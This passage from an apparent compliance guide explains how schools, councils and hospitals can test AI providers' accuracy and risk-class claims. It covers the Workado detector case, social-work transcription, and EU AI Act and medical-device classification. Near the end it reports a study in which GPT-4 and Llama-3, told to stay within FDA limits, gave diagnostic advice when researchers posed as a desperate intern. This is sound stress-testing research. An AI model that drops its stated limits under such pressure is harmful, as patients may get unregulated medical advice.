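This gives *a* = 0.958, so the model would wrongly flag about 4% of human texts. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical pieces of homework, 100 of them written by AI.

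| Who wrote the homework | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI (100) | 53 | 47 |
| Pupils (900) | 38 | 862 |

Of the 91 pieces the detector flags, 38 (about 42%) are honest work. The real rates for homework could be better or worse, because homework differs from both research papers and marketing copy.

The FTC said in an April 2025 press release that the detector did "no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true for AI texts, but the detector wrongly flagged fewer human-written texts than a coin toss would have, which is half of them. The FTC had a good case without the comparison, since the detector's accuracy of 74.5% was far below the claimed 98%.

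Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, it may advertise a detector's accuracy only if it has reliable evidence. It must keep the test data and its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected use, and it must email its subscribers about the settlement. The order imposes no fine for the past claims. Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the agency thought the order's ban on unsupported claims was enough.

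Buyers may not get to see the evidence either. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web pages. The final order refers to a provision on public statements but doesn't contain one.

A school could have shown this claim to be false more easily than any of the others. It needed to ask Workado which model the detector used and then read the students' published results. If Workado had refused to name the model, the school could have tested the detector on homework written before ChatGPT existed. The detector should have labelled all of it as human-written.

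### AI transcription in social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied how social workers use tools that record conversations and draft notes from them. For *Scribe and Prejudice?*, published in February 2026, it interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to a detailed commentary on the study by the organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

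Providers design and market these tools for administrative tasks such as note-taking, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Like the instructions for the hospital's tool in the first section, that description makes the tools sound harmless. But colleagues also use a social worker's notes as evidence when deciding whether a child can stay at home or how much help an adult receives, often years later and without having met the family.

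Councils relied mainly on their social workers to catch mistakes. The social workers accepted full responsibility for the tools, according to a passage from the study quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, but they disagreed widely about how reliable the tools were and what human oversight meant. Some may therefore check the output much less carefully than others.

The researchers found that many social workers liked the tools and saved time with them, but also warned of bias, hallucinations and new ways official records could misrepresent people's experiences. They called the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, adds that evaluations put efficiency ahead of results for the people receiving care.

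Interviews can't show how often the tools make mistakes. With an average of just over two people interviewed per council, they also can't reliably show how councils compare. The study doesn't establish that a particular provider made a false claim. It is in this list because councils accepted the description "administrative" and then measured saved time, which is what an administrative tool is supposed to deliver.

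In *Scribe and prejudice* (2026), Imogen Parker of the institute calls for strong regulation, testing and guidance, and also says that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people in their care. A council can check a tool before new rules arrive. During a trial, it could compare a sample of recordings with the finished notes and, where that is safe, ask the people in those notes whether they match what they said. If the council counted only the hours saved, it would rate a tool highly even if social workers saved the time by no longer reading the notes.

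### Products in the wrong class

There is still no well-documented case of an authority formally ruling that a provider had put a foundation-model product for schools, hospitals or councils in too low a risk class. This is unsurprising under the AI Act, because its high-risk duties don't apply yet.

One of the two closest examples is an American warning letter to Exer Labs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some simple medical devices from the notification that a maker must normally file before selling a new one. Exer Labs had listed its AI screening product, Exer Scan, in an exempt group, "measuring exercise equipment". In February 2025 the FDA (2025) wrote that it had reviewed the company's website and concluded that the product needed authorisation, because the company was promoting it for screening and diagnosis, which the exemption doesn't cover.

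In August 2025 the FDA (2025) sent a similar letter to SeniorLife Technologies after inspecting the company. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the agency objected that the company marketed its app to screen for and "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease, again under the exemption for exercise equipment.

A warning letter states the agency's view and lets the company respond, so it isn't a final ruling. It is also unclear whether either product uses a foundation model. The cases are useful to buyers mainly because the evidence against Exer was on a public website. A clinic could have found the same mismatch by comparing the company's sales pages with the description of the exempt group, just as the school can compare its study assistant's brochure with the ban on grading.

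A company might move a product to a higher class to correct a mistake, to add functions or to reassure hospitals, so the move doesn't prove that the old class was wrong. TORTUS, a British company, makes a note-taking tool for doctors that uses a language model. In the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, the UK's medical-device regulator described the tool as "self-declared" in Class I, the lowest class. The NHS Innovation Accelerator later announced, in *NIA innovator TORTUS achieves Class IIa medical device status*, that the company had reached the next class up. Neither document says that TORTUS had misclassified the tool.

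### What the cases share

Providers often relied on evidence from a different setting than the one where the product was used. Workado had results for academic writing but sold its detector for marketing copy. Whisper transcribes clear speech very well, but that is little evidence of how it will handle a consultation full of pauses. A provider can make this mistake even when it reports its test results truthfully. Buyers should therefore ask which texts, recordings or patients a figure comes from before they ask how high it is.

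OpenAI warned against high-stakes uses of Whisper, and the Norwegian students published their model's weak results, but this information may not have reached the people who used the finished products. The first section describes the same gap in the supply chain, but here the developers had been fairly open. The companies between them and the users did not pass the information on or did not act on it.

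Another weakness was the reliance on staff to catch errors. Doctors were supposed to correct Nabla's drafts, the London practice supervised its use of Annie, and councils left the checking to social workers. Review works only if the reviewer has time and something to compare the text with. Nabla's users had no recording, and a busy social worker may have one but no time to listen to it.

Public authorities acted late in both cases. Workado had been advertising its detector for about two and a half years when the FTC announced its case in April 2025, and the company had already dropped the 98% claim by then. Texas settled with Pieces 13 months after the company announced its first million summaries. Both settlements mostly regulate what the companies may claim in future. They gave hospitals and schools that had relied on the earlier figures better information, but no compensation.

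Investigators, academics, a whistleblower and a patient made these problems public. No school, hospital or council did so by testing a product and publishing the result. Some may have run good tests and quietly bought something else, which would not appear in news reports.

### Why a list of failures can mislead

These cases show how assurances can fail, but they are not a representative sample of the market and can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Products that work well are seldom investigated, and neither are products whose errors nobody notices, such as a predicted grade that is slightly too low.

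The list is also biased towards failures that are easy to prove. A regulator can check a claim of 98.3% accuracy, but has almost nothing to check when a company puts a "low-risk AI" badge on its website, as the study assistant's provider did. Vague claims are probably more common among failed assurances than this list suggests. Most of the enforcement cases are also American, because consumer protection agencies there have already brought cases over AI advertising.

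A check chosen in hindsight because it would have exposed Workado might also flag many sound products. In Kuehnert and colleagues' sample, 54% of the vendors gave no performance results. Suppose that 54 of every 100 products come without results, and that 10 of the 100 have a serious hidden fault, all of them among those 54. Then only about 19% of the products without results are faulty. Missing results would therefore give the council good reason to ask more questions about the summariser, but not to reject it outright.

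## Classifying the actual use under the EU AI Act

A school or council that doubts a provider's low-risk label can apply the AI Act's test to its planned use. It describes the use, looks for it on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III and, if it is there, checks whether the filter exempts the product. Most of this takes no technical knowledge, but the deployer has to know what the product outputs and how staff use that output.

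The draft that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 is the most detailed guide to the test. One of its three parts covers Annex III and has dozens of examples from schools and public services. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in its blog post *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December 2026, so an organisation that classifies a product now should date its reasoning and reread the relevant examples later.

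### Describing the use

The deployer starts by writing down who uses which output for which decision. "Revision support" is too vague, because it hides what teachers do with the dashboard. For the school and the council, the record might look like this:

| Who | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Explanations and practice questions | What to revise next |
| Teacher | Topics the pupil got wrong | What to teach again |
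| Teacher | Predicted grade | Which maths group the pupil joins |
| Social worker before a visit | One-page summary | What to ask the person |
| Social worker after a visit | One-page summary | How many hours of care the person gets |

The record should cover staff habits as well as official policy, including whether some social workers read only the summary on busy days.

Each row needs its own classification because one product can have both harmless and high-risk uses. A single high-risk purpose makes the product high-risk. In its discussion of credit scoring, the European Commission says the provider then has to show compliance only for that purpose.

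The deployer applies the test first to the provider's intended purpose, to check whether the label is right, and then to the planned use in its own records, to check whether that use is high-risk. If only the planned use is high-risk, the label may be correct, and the deployer risks taking on the provider's legal role.

The first item on the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* is whether the product is an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output. Products built on foundation models do this, but a spreadsheet that averages marks probably doesn't.

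### Finding the use on the list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, and only those count. A product isn't high-risk just because a school bought it, and a deployer can't add a use to the list, even one that seems equally dangerous.

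Annex III lists four uses of AI in education. Point 3(a) covers deciding admissions and assigning people to institutions or courses, and point 3(b) covers evaluating learning outcomes. Point 3(c) covers assessing what level of education someone should receive, and point 3(d) covers detecting cheating during tests.

Annex III covers software that watches pupils for cheating in an exam. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, it does not cover software that checks homework for plagiarism, because nobody is supervising a test. A detector of AI-written text, like Workado's, would probably fall outside for the same reason when a teacher runs it on homework. Such a detector can still flag a lot of honest work, as the previous section showed. A school that takes "outside Annex III" to mean "safe", when it only describes the law's scope, could punish many pupils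 unfairly.

For the council, the relevant entry is point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. This assistance includes social services for people in dependency or old age, according to the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 58*), and the Commission's draft mentions long-term care, so home care counts.

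The European Commission counts the level of a benefit as part of eligibility, so a provider can't exclude a system from point 5(a) by arguing that the council's residents are already eligible and only their number of hours is undecided. Point 5(a) also covers systems that others use on a public authority's behalf, so it still applies if the council hires a private agency to do the assessments.

### Why human review does not lower the class

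A product's class depends on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use, and the European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change that purpose. A tool for placing pupils in courses, for example, is still a placement tool when a teacher approves each placement. Providers often argue that a product is low-risk because a person makes the final decision, but that argument fails at this stage of the test.

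The structure of the Act supports this reading. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight were enough to make a system no longer high-risk, a provider that met this requirement would be exempt from all the others.

The draft's example of fraud detection illustrates a practical reason as well. A system flags applications for sickness benefits as suspicious, and a case handler then decides whether there was fraud. The Commission still treats the system as high-risk, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny and delay. An honest applicant can wait weeks for money even if the case handler decides correctly.

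Careful human review makes some errors less likely to cause harm, and a deployer can take that into account in its own risk rating. Review can also matter for the filter, but only as evidence of how small a task the system performs. The Commission says that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

### Products with many purposes

Social workers may paste case notes into a general office assistant that the council already pays for, rather than into a dedicated summariser. The classification then depends on how the provider presents the assistant.

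Broad marketing brings high-risk uses into a product's intended purpose, even if the terms of service disclaim them (see the first section). The council therefore has to read all the materials together, including the usage policy, the technical documentation and any contract. The European Commission expects limits on use to be clear, concrete and coherent across all of them.

Suppose a provider's terms exclude "decisions about public benefits", but a customer story on its website describes a town whose staff use the assistant to assess care needs faster. The exclusion would then count for little. It would probably hold if the website, manual and sales presentation all repeated it and none showed such a use.

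Read literally, the draft could make almost any general assistant high-risk unless its provider excludes the listed uses. Many providers will probably add exclusions everywhere. Their labels would then be more accurate, but social workers would still paste the same information into the assistant, and the council would bear more of the responsibility.

### The four filter conditions

A use on the list can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets at least one of the four conditions of the filter in Article 6(3). The filter doesn't apply to AI in regulated products, so it can't exempt the hospital's note-taking tool if that tool is high-risk as a medical device.

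Under all the conditions, the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act's preamble defines this as having no effect on the substance of the decision. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, but it also says that no separate risk assessment is needed once a condition applies. These two instructions conflict when a task looks minor but in practice decides the case. A cautious deployer would check both whether the task fits a condition and whether it could change the decision.

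Condition (a) covers narrow procedural tasks, such as converting scans into text, sorting documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates. One of the Commission's examples is a system that files the documents in a visa application. The system qualifies as long as it doesn't rank or hide documents, mark them as more or less useful, or suggest what to do next. Each of those would involve judging the content.

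Under condition (b), the system may improve the result of a completed human activity. For example, a tool could correct the grammar in a social worker's finished assessment or point out that two paragraphs contradict each other. If the tool proposed eight hours of care where she had written twelve, it would be offering a different result. The Commission notes that lawmakers deliberately chose the word "improve" rather than "review".

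Condition (c) lets a system look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them. The standard example is a tool that detects when a teacher suddenly grades similar work more harshly. The system has a larger role here than under the other conditions, because its findings can lead someone to change a decision. But the human assessment must be complete before the system compares it with earlier ones, and the system must not propose a new assessment. Any change needs a proper human review of the original evidence. The council could use such a tool to check whether one team grants fewer hours than another in similar cases.

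The summariser's provider relies on condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks such as indexing, searching and linking files. A system may also give the decision-maker general information, such as the legal provisions that apply to a type of benefit, but it must not make a specific recommendation or evaluate the case at hand.

Lawyers emphasise different aspects of these conditions. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* calls the picture mixed, because the draft also lets through several tools that work directly on people's applications, including some that summarise medical reports. Both are right, because the draft's general explanation is strict but some of its examples are surprisingly generous.

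### Profiling rules out the filter

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task. The Act takes its definition of profiling from European data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour, reliability or performance at work.

AI processing is always automated, so the deployer only needs to ask whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates a person. The second question is harder. The European Commission looks for some prediction, assessment or judgement about the person, so sorting people by age or height doesn't necessarily count. The summariser repeats a recorded fact if it copies "fell in the kitchen in March" from a case note, but it evaluates the person's health if it adds "high risk of further falls".

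The person profiled doesn't have to be the one whose case is being decided. In another example, a system that looks for inconsistent recruitment decisions also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This profiles the recruiters, so the filter no longer applies. The council's comparison of teams could fall outside the filter for the same reason if it scored individual social workers.

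One of the education examples is hard to reconcile with this definition. A supervisor of an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission allows the filter here because the system improves a completed human activity, the supervisor's observation. But the system uses personal data to evaluate a named student's behaviour, which looks very much like profiling, and a suspicion is hardly a completed assessment. A school would be unwise to rely on this example unless it remains in the final version.

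### Linked tools and agents

Providers could try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a sensitive task among several tools that look harmless. The European Commission therefore treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

Suppose the council's software has three parts. One sorts the case notes, another summarises them, and a third uses the summary to suggest a care package. The sorting tool would pass the filter if the council used it alone, but it doesn't pass here because its output feeds the suggestion. A sorting tool that staff use separately to find old letters could still be exempt.

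The same principle applies to AI agents, whose classification depends on whether their steps together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent might search a resident's file, compare it with the care rules and draft a decision letter, with each step looking like office work. One passage of the draft seems to deny the filter to any system that is part of a complex interconnected one, such as an agent. An earlier passage limits the rule to linked actions with an intended high-risk purpose. The narrower version makes more sense, since the broader one would deny the filter even to an agent that only renames files.

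The draft also leaves open what happens when the customer connects the products. If the council links a summariser from one company to a planning tool from another, neither provider may have intended the combination. The council should classify the whole chain itself, because nobody else has seen it.

### Outside the list or exempt from it

A provider can classify a product as not high-risk in two ways. It can rely on the filter in Article 6(3), but then it must document its assessment and register the product. If it believes the product's purpose is outside Annex III, it doesn't have to do either.

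For an exempt system, the European Commission expects the provider to write an assessment that describes the intended purpose and explains why that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. The provider also has to name the filter condition it relies on, give its reasons, and explain why the system doesn't profile anyone. A deployer can use the same headings for its own note, which makes any disagreement with the provider easy to find.

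A provider can claim that a product's purpose is outside Annex III, or that it is listed there but exempt. Either route frees the provider and the deployer from the Act's high-risk duties, but only the exemption requires paperwork, so providers have a reason to prefer the first. A buyer should ask which route the provider took, since both claims can't be true of the same purpose. A salesperson who uses "we are outside Annex III" and "we are exempt" interchangeably may not know what the company decided.

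Whether a tool falls outside a listed use, or falls within it but is exempt, depends on the exact wording of that use. The European Commission places a migration tool that only writes neutral summaries of interviews outside the entry on lie detectors, because the tool doesn't assess deception. The Commission places a public benefits tool that summarises medical reports within point 5(a), but exempts it. Both tools write summaries, but only the second needs a written assessment.

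### The school's study assistant

When pupils use the study assistant to revise, it is outside the high-risk class. If they chose it themselves, the European Commission excludes it as long as it doesn't lead to a recognised qualification. That exclusion no longer applies when the school requires pupils to use the assistant. The product can still stay outside the class, because the Commission applies point 3(b) only to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or takes place at the end of a formal unit. This leaves out formative evaluation, which helps pupils improve while they are learning.

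A teacher who sees on the dashboard that half the class has misunderstood fractions, and reteaches the topic, is using the assistant formatively. The Commission's draft explicitly excludes tutoring systems that give personal feedback and platforms that show teachers how pupils are progressing.

The classification changes when the assistant's reports inform grades. The draft includes an example of almost the same product, a learning assistant that reports each pupil's grades, strengths and weaknesses at the end of every unit. Its feedback is formative, but teachers also use the reports when deciding grades at the end of the period, so the Commission classes it as high-risk. It makes no difference that the teacher sets the final grade, or that most pupils only see practice questions.

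The school actually plans to use the predicted grades to assign pupils to maths groups, which points to 3(c) instead. The Commission's examples there include a tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes for incoming students. It is less clear whether every maths group is a "level of education". A group that covers less material and leads to an easier exam probably is, but a seating plan for one lesson is not. If the groups last a year, the school should assume the use is on the list.

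The filter is unlikely to exempt the study assistant. Predicting a grade means evaluating a particular pupil, so it is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task. The Commission exempts a grade calculator, but that tool only averages marks pupils have already received. The study assistant predicts a pupil's future performance from logged answers, which is almost certainly profiling, and profiling alone would rule out an exemption.

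An assistant that chooses what a pupil learns next is harder to classify. Suppose it stops offering a pupil difficult algebra for a whole term because of early mistakes, and no teacher ever sees a grade. The Commission lists adaptive systems that adjust difficulty among those outside the high-risk class. But a few paragraphs earlier, it names automatic steering towards remedial or more advanced material as one of the purposes of evaluating learning outcomes. The Act's wording supports the earlier passage, since point 3(b) includes cases in which the outcomes "are used to steer the learning process".

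The Commission has a good practical reason for its narrower reading, since otherwise every vocabulary app that repeats difficult words could be high-risk. A court might still follow the Act's wording instead. A school can reasonably treat small adjustments as formative, but it should be more careful when the assistant keeps pupils away from parts of the curriculum for months.

### The council's summariser

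The summariser's class can change as the council uses it for more. The classifications in the table are based on the draft's examples where they exist and on its general rules otherwise.

| What the tool does | Likely class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts case notes by date and marks duplicates | Exempt | Procedural task |
| Looks up a resident's age in the file | Exempt | Existing fact, no evaluation |
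| Summarises notes that the social worker also reads | Probably exempt | Supports her reading |
| Summarises notes that nobody else reads before deciding | Probably high-risk | Shapes the decision |
| Explains how the care rules apply to this resident | High-risk | Legal answer about the case |
| Suggests how many hours the resident needs | High-risk | Evaluates eligibility |
| Ranks residents for scarce home-care hours | High-risk | Affects access to care |

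The first and last rows are easy to classify. The European Commission gives a system that allocates limited home-care hours as an example of high-risk AI. It also treats a chatbot that gives case handlers facts such as an applicant's age as exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the individual application as high-risk. If a council adds a question box to its summariser, the tool could give both kinds of answer, so the council would have to restrict the questions or treat the tool as high-risk.

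The middle rows are difficult to classify. The provider's best argument is the Commission's example of a system that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits. The system is exempt because it only summarises and because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Human review seems to count towards the exemption here, although elsewhere in the draft it does not. The two passages are compatible only if the case handler uses the summary to find her way around the reports and then reads them. If she decides from the summary alone, the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

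The length of the source text also matters, although the draft doesn't discuss it. A summary of a three-page medical report can keep nearly everything important, but a one-page summary of several years of home care notes has to leave out most of them. By choosing which notes to keep, the tool in effect sorts them into useful and less useful. If it leaves out the fall at night, the social worker has no reason to look for it. The Commission's explanation of condition (a) rules out this kind of sorting.

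In another example, the draft exempts a tool that records and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, provided that the case handler was present and can check the summary. This example doesn't help the provider, because the council's social worker was not present when colleagues wrote notes about the resident four years ago. She can check the page only by reading the file, and the council wants the tool in order to save her that work.

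The council could therefore accept the provider's classification for preparing visits and reject it for decisions about hours, at least on days when staff rely on the page alone. Its note should record that the provider may still be right about the intended purpose, which may pass the filter if the instructions tell social workers to read the relevant notes before every decision. The council would then have to change how its staff use the product or treat its own use as high-risk. If it can't tell which examples apply, it can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or the national market surveillance authority, preferably attaching its table of uses.

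## Checking whether a hospital tool is a medical device

Annex III has no entry for clinical note-taking, so the hospital can't classify its tool the way the council classified the summariser. It has to start with medical-device law, because under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI that is itself a regulated product is high-risk only if the rules for that product require an outside body to examine it. A provider that puts the tool in too low a device class may therefore also avoid the Act's high-risk duties.

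### How software becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer (device law's word for the provider) intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A program that plans nurses' shifts isn't a device just because a hospital uses it or because it contains a language model.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026 by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains how this test applies to tools that listen to consultations. As under the AI Act, sales material helps determine the intended purpose, and a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help a manufacturer that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

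Two of the MHRA's examples are tools that only summarise what the doctor and patient said. The MHRA counts just one of them as a medical device, because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

### Who checks each class

Device law in Britain and the EU puts medical devices in Class I, IIa, IIb or III. For most Class I products, the manufacturer compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets the rules and registers it. Registration puts the product in a database but doesn't mean the regulator has approved it.

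An outside body, called an approved body in Britain and a notified body in the EU, has to certify any product in Class IIa or above. In the EU, this body audits the manufacturer's quality management and reads technical files, which contain the risk analysis, software tests and clinical evidence. For Class IIa, it reads the files for only a sample of the manufacturer's products. It then returns for regular audits. The certificate covers the manufacturer's stated purpose, and the body doesn't test the product on a particular hospital's patients.

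Lawmakers let manufacturers certify Class I products themselves because these products should do little harm if something goes wrong. This is sensible for a walking stick, but manufacturers also choose the class. If a manufacturer wrongly chooses Class I, no outside examiner checks the product, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

### Britain's changing rules for note-taking tools

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, first published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, the lawyer Sinclair McAusland interpreted it as treating a tool as a medical device if it produces summaries for a medical purpose. According to a conference presentation by Megan Prictor, NHS England told health organisations in June 2025 to stop using AI scribes that were not registered for medical use.

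In October 2025, NHS England announced a national list of ambient voice technology suppliers. Its notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), required each supplier to hold Class I status. The list opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers and had grown to 30 by July.

The MHRA's July guidance then took many of these products out of device law. A tool that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a doctor to review is not a device. In a joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England told hospitals to pay close attention to what their chosen tool can do and to make sure it has any certification it needs. The 2025 warning therefore no longer applies to every unregistered tool, but it still makes sense for one that suggests diagnoses.

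NHS England updated its guidance on the same day, but seems to have left an older passage in place. The third version of *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states in an appendix that a tool that uses generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device". The MHRA's examples suggest that it would not. A hospital should follow the MHRA here, since the MHRA enforces device law, but should also record which document it relied on. The MHRA warns that its guidance isn't a definitive statement of the law.

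NHS England tells buyers using its supplier list to assess each product's device status independently instead of relying on what the supplier declares. It makes only preliminary checks that a supplier's entry is complete, endorses none of the suppliers, and now expects registration with the MHRA only "as applicable". This also applies to trials, which may last four months at most.

British rules will probably change again. An official commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government has accepted all of them. Until new rules replace them, the 2002 regulations and the July guidance apply.

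### The European Union's software rule

Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets out the risk classes for medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes also starts at Class IIa. All other medical software is Class I.

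A note-taking tool can therefore rarely be Class I. If it only keeps a record, it probably has no medical purpose and isn't a medical device. If its maker intends the notes to inform diagnosis or treatment, it is at least Class IIa. A provider that claims Class I has the difficult task of explaining which medical purpose the tool serves without informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

Under a transition period, software can legally keep a Class I label until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer declared it Class I before the Regulation took effect in May 2021 and it hasn't changed significantly since. A tool built on a recent foundation model is unlikely to qualify. The European Commission proposed changes to the Regulation in December 2025, including to Rule 11, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on these classes.

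Great Britain still uses classification rules from the older EU directive, which are more lenient towards software. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation. The same tool could therefore be Class I in Glasgow and Class IIa in Belfast.

### American rules on decision support

The United States leaves some software that advises doctors out of device law altogether. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The version of 6 January 2026 replaced one from 2022. Software has to meet four criteria:

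1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists signals from laboratory tests and from signal acquisition systems among those that rule out the exemption.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

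A tool that transcribes a consultation and suggests possible diagnoses from the text might pass the first criterion, but it would fail if it also analysed the sound of the patient's cough for signs of pneumonia. The exemption covers software that advises professionals. Software that advises patients or carers is generally a device, according to the training company CITI Program.

The fourth criterion is the difficult one for a language model to meet. The model can write a convincing reason for any diagnosis it suggests, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the suggestion. A doctor can still check the reason against the patient's symptoms, and under a generous reading of the criterion, the reason could count as the basis for the suggestion. But the FDA doesn't think independent review is realistic in an emergency, because the doctor has no time for it.

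The 2026 version is more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA used to treat such software as a device. It now says it won't enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

### The hospital's tool, function by function

The table applies these rules to what a note-taking tool might do. The British entries follow the MHRA's examples where they exist. The EU and American entries are less certain because they are based only on the general rules.

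| Function | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summarises what was said | Not a device | Probably not, unless meant to inform decisions | Probably not a device |
| Suggests codes for conditions named aloud | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
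| Deduces codes from symptoms | Probably a device | Probably a device, Class IIa or higher | A device unless it meets the four criteria |
| Suggests diagnoses | Device, usually Class IIa | Device, Class IIa or higher | A device unless it meets the four criteria |
| Orders tests without review | Device | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device |

Transcription is an easier case than summarising, because the doctor heard the conversation and can recognise a wrong word. The MHRA exempts summaries on the assumption that they add nothing to what the doctor and patient said and that the doctor reviews them. This is a reasonable legal line, but a summary can still leave out a symptom, just as the council's summary can leave out a fall.

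Hospitals use standard clinical codes to record conditions, and some AI tools suggest these codes. In Britain, the MHRA exempts such a tool from medical device rules only if it suggests codes for terms that somebody explicitly mentioned. If the doctor says "type 2 diabetes" and the tool offers the matching code, it is looking up a term. If the patient mentions only thirst and weight loss and the tool offers the same code, it is making a diagnosis. A hospital can ask the provider which of these the tool does, and the answer will often depend on how the tool is configured.

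A tool that suggests diagnoses is a medical device in both Britain and the EU. In Britain, its class depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA says a tool does this if it names the disease by itself, provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or comes with claims that it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. Very few tools that suggest diagnoses will meet none of these conditions. A tool that calculates how likely a patient is to have a disease, so that doctors can choose a treatment, is Class IIa. One that suggests only treatments may have a better chance of staying in Class I in Britain, but not in the EU, where Rule 11 also covers treatment decisions.

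The regulators disagree most about the doctor's role. In the United States, software that suggests a diagnosis can fall outside device law if a doctor can check the suggestion. In Britain and the EU, the software still has a medical purpose even if a doctor checks its suggestions, just as human review doesn't take a listed use out of Annex III. An American provider's statement that its product "is not a medical device" can therefore be true in the United States but false in Britain or the EU, so the hospital should ask which country's law the statement refers to.

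The provider describes the hospital's tool as a Class I device for documentation only. Under the July guidance, a tool for documentation only isn't a device in Britain, so the two parts of that description conflict. The provider may have registered the tool in 2025 just to get onto the supplier list. Or it may have intended a medical function, in which case Class I could be too low. Asking the provider why it classed the tool as a device should show which explanation is right.

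### The text box

The hospital's doctors want to type diagnostic questions into the box for editing the draft. The MHRA gives a similar example of a tool that is a medical device. Its manufacturer describes it as a summariser and adds disclaimers, but the sales material promotes an "insights" feature that can suggest diagnoses.

The hospital's provider hasn't advertised anything like this. The MHRA says that users' misuse doesn't by itself give a product a new intended purpose, so the doctors' questions alone wouldn't change the tool's legal class. But the MHRA expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to use warnings only after they have tried safer designs. NHS England raises the same problem with free-text boxes and wants suppliers to explain what stops doctors from using them to get diagnoses, especially if the product isn't registered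 as a device.

A common safeguard is a standing instruction that tells the model not to give such advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this safeguard in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They gave two general models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, the FDA's criteria for software that isn't a device and told the models to stay within them. Then they asked for advice on preventive care and medical emergencies. They counted an answer as device-like if it went beyond the criteria, for example by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

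Both models kept to the limits on questions about preventive care. On questions about emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 100% of its answers and Llama-3 in 52%. The researchers also posed as an intern desperate for help, and tried a longer instruction with examples of allowed and forbidden advice. The table shows the share of device-like answers to the intern.

| Model | Criteria only | Criteria with examples |
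|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 68% |
| Llama-3 | 36% | 76% |

The examples helped GPT-4 a little and made Llama-3 much worse, so a provider can't assume that a more detailed instruction is safer.

The hospital shouldn't apply these rates to its own tool. The two models are old, newer ones may follow instructions better, and a finished product may have filters that the bare models lacked. An outpatient clinic also sees few emergencies. And the study measured whether the advice was of a kind that the FDA regulates, not whether it was bad, so a model that recommended the right treatment for a stroke would count as a failure. But the study does show that a provider's assurance that "we have told the model not to diagnose" isn't enough, and the hospital needs to check whether the box actually refuses.

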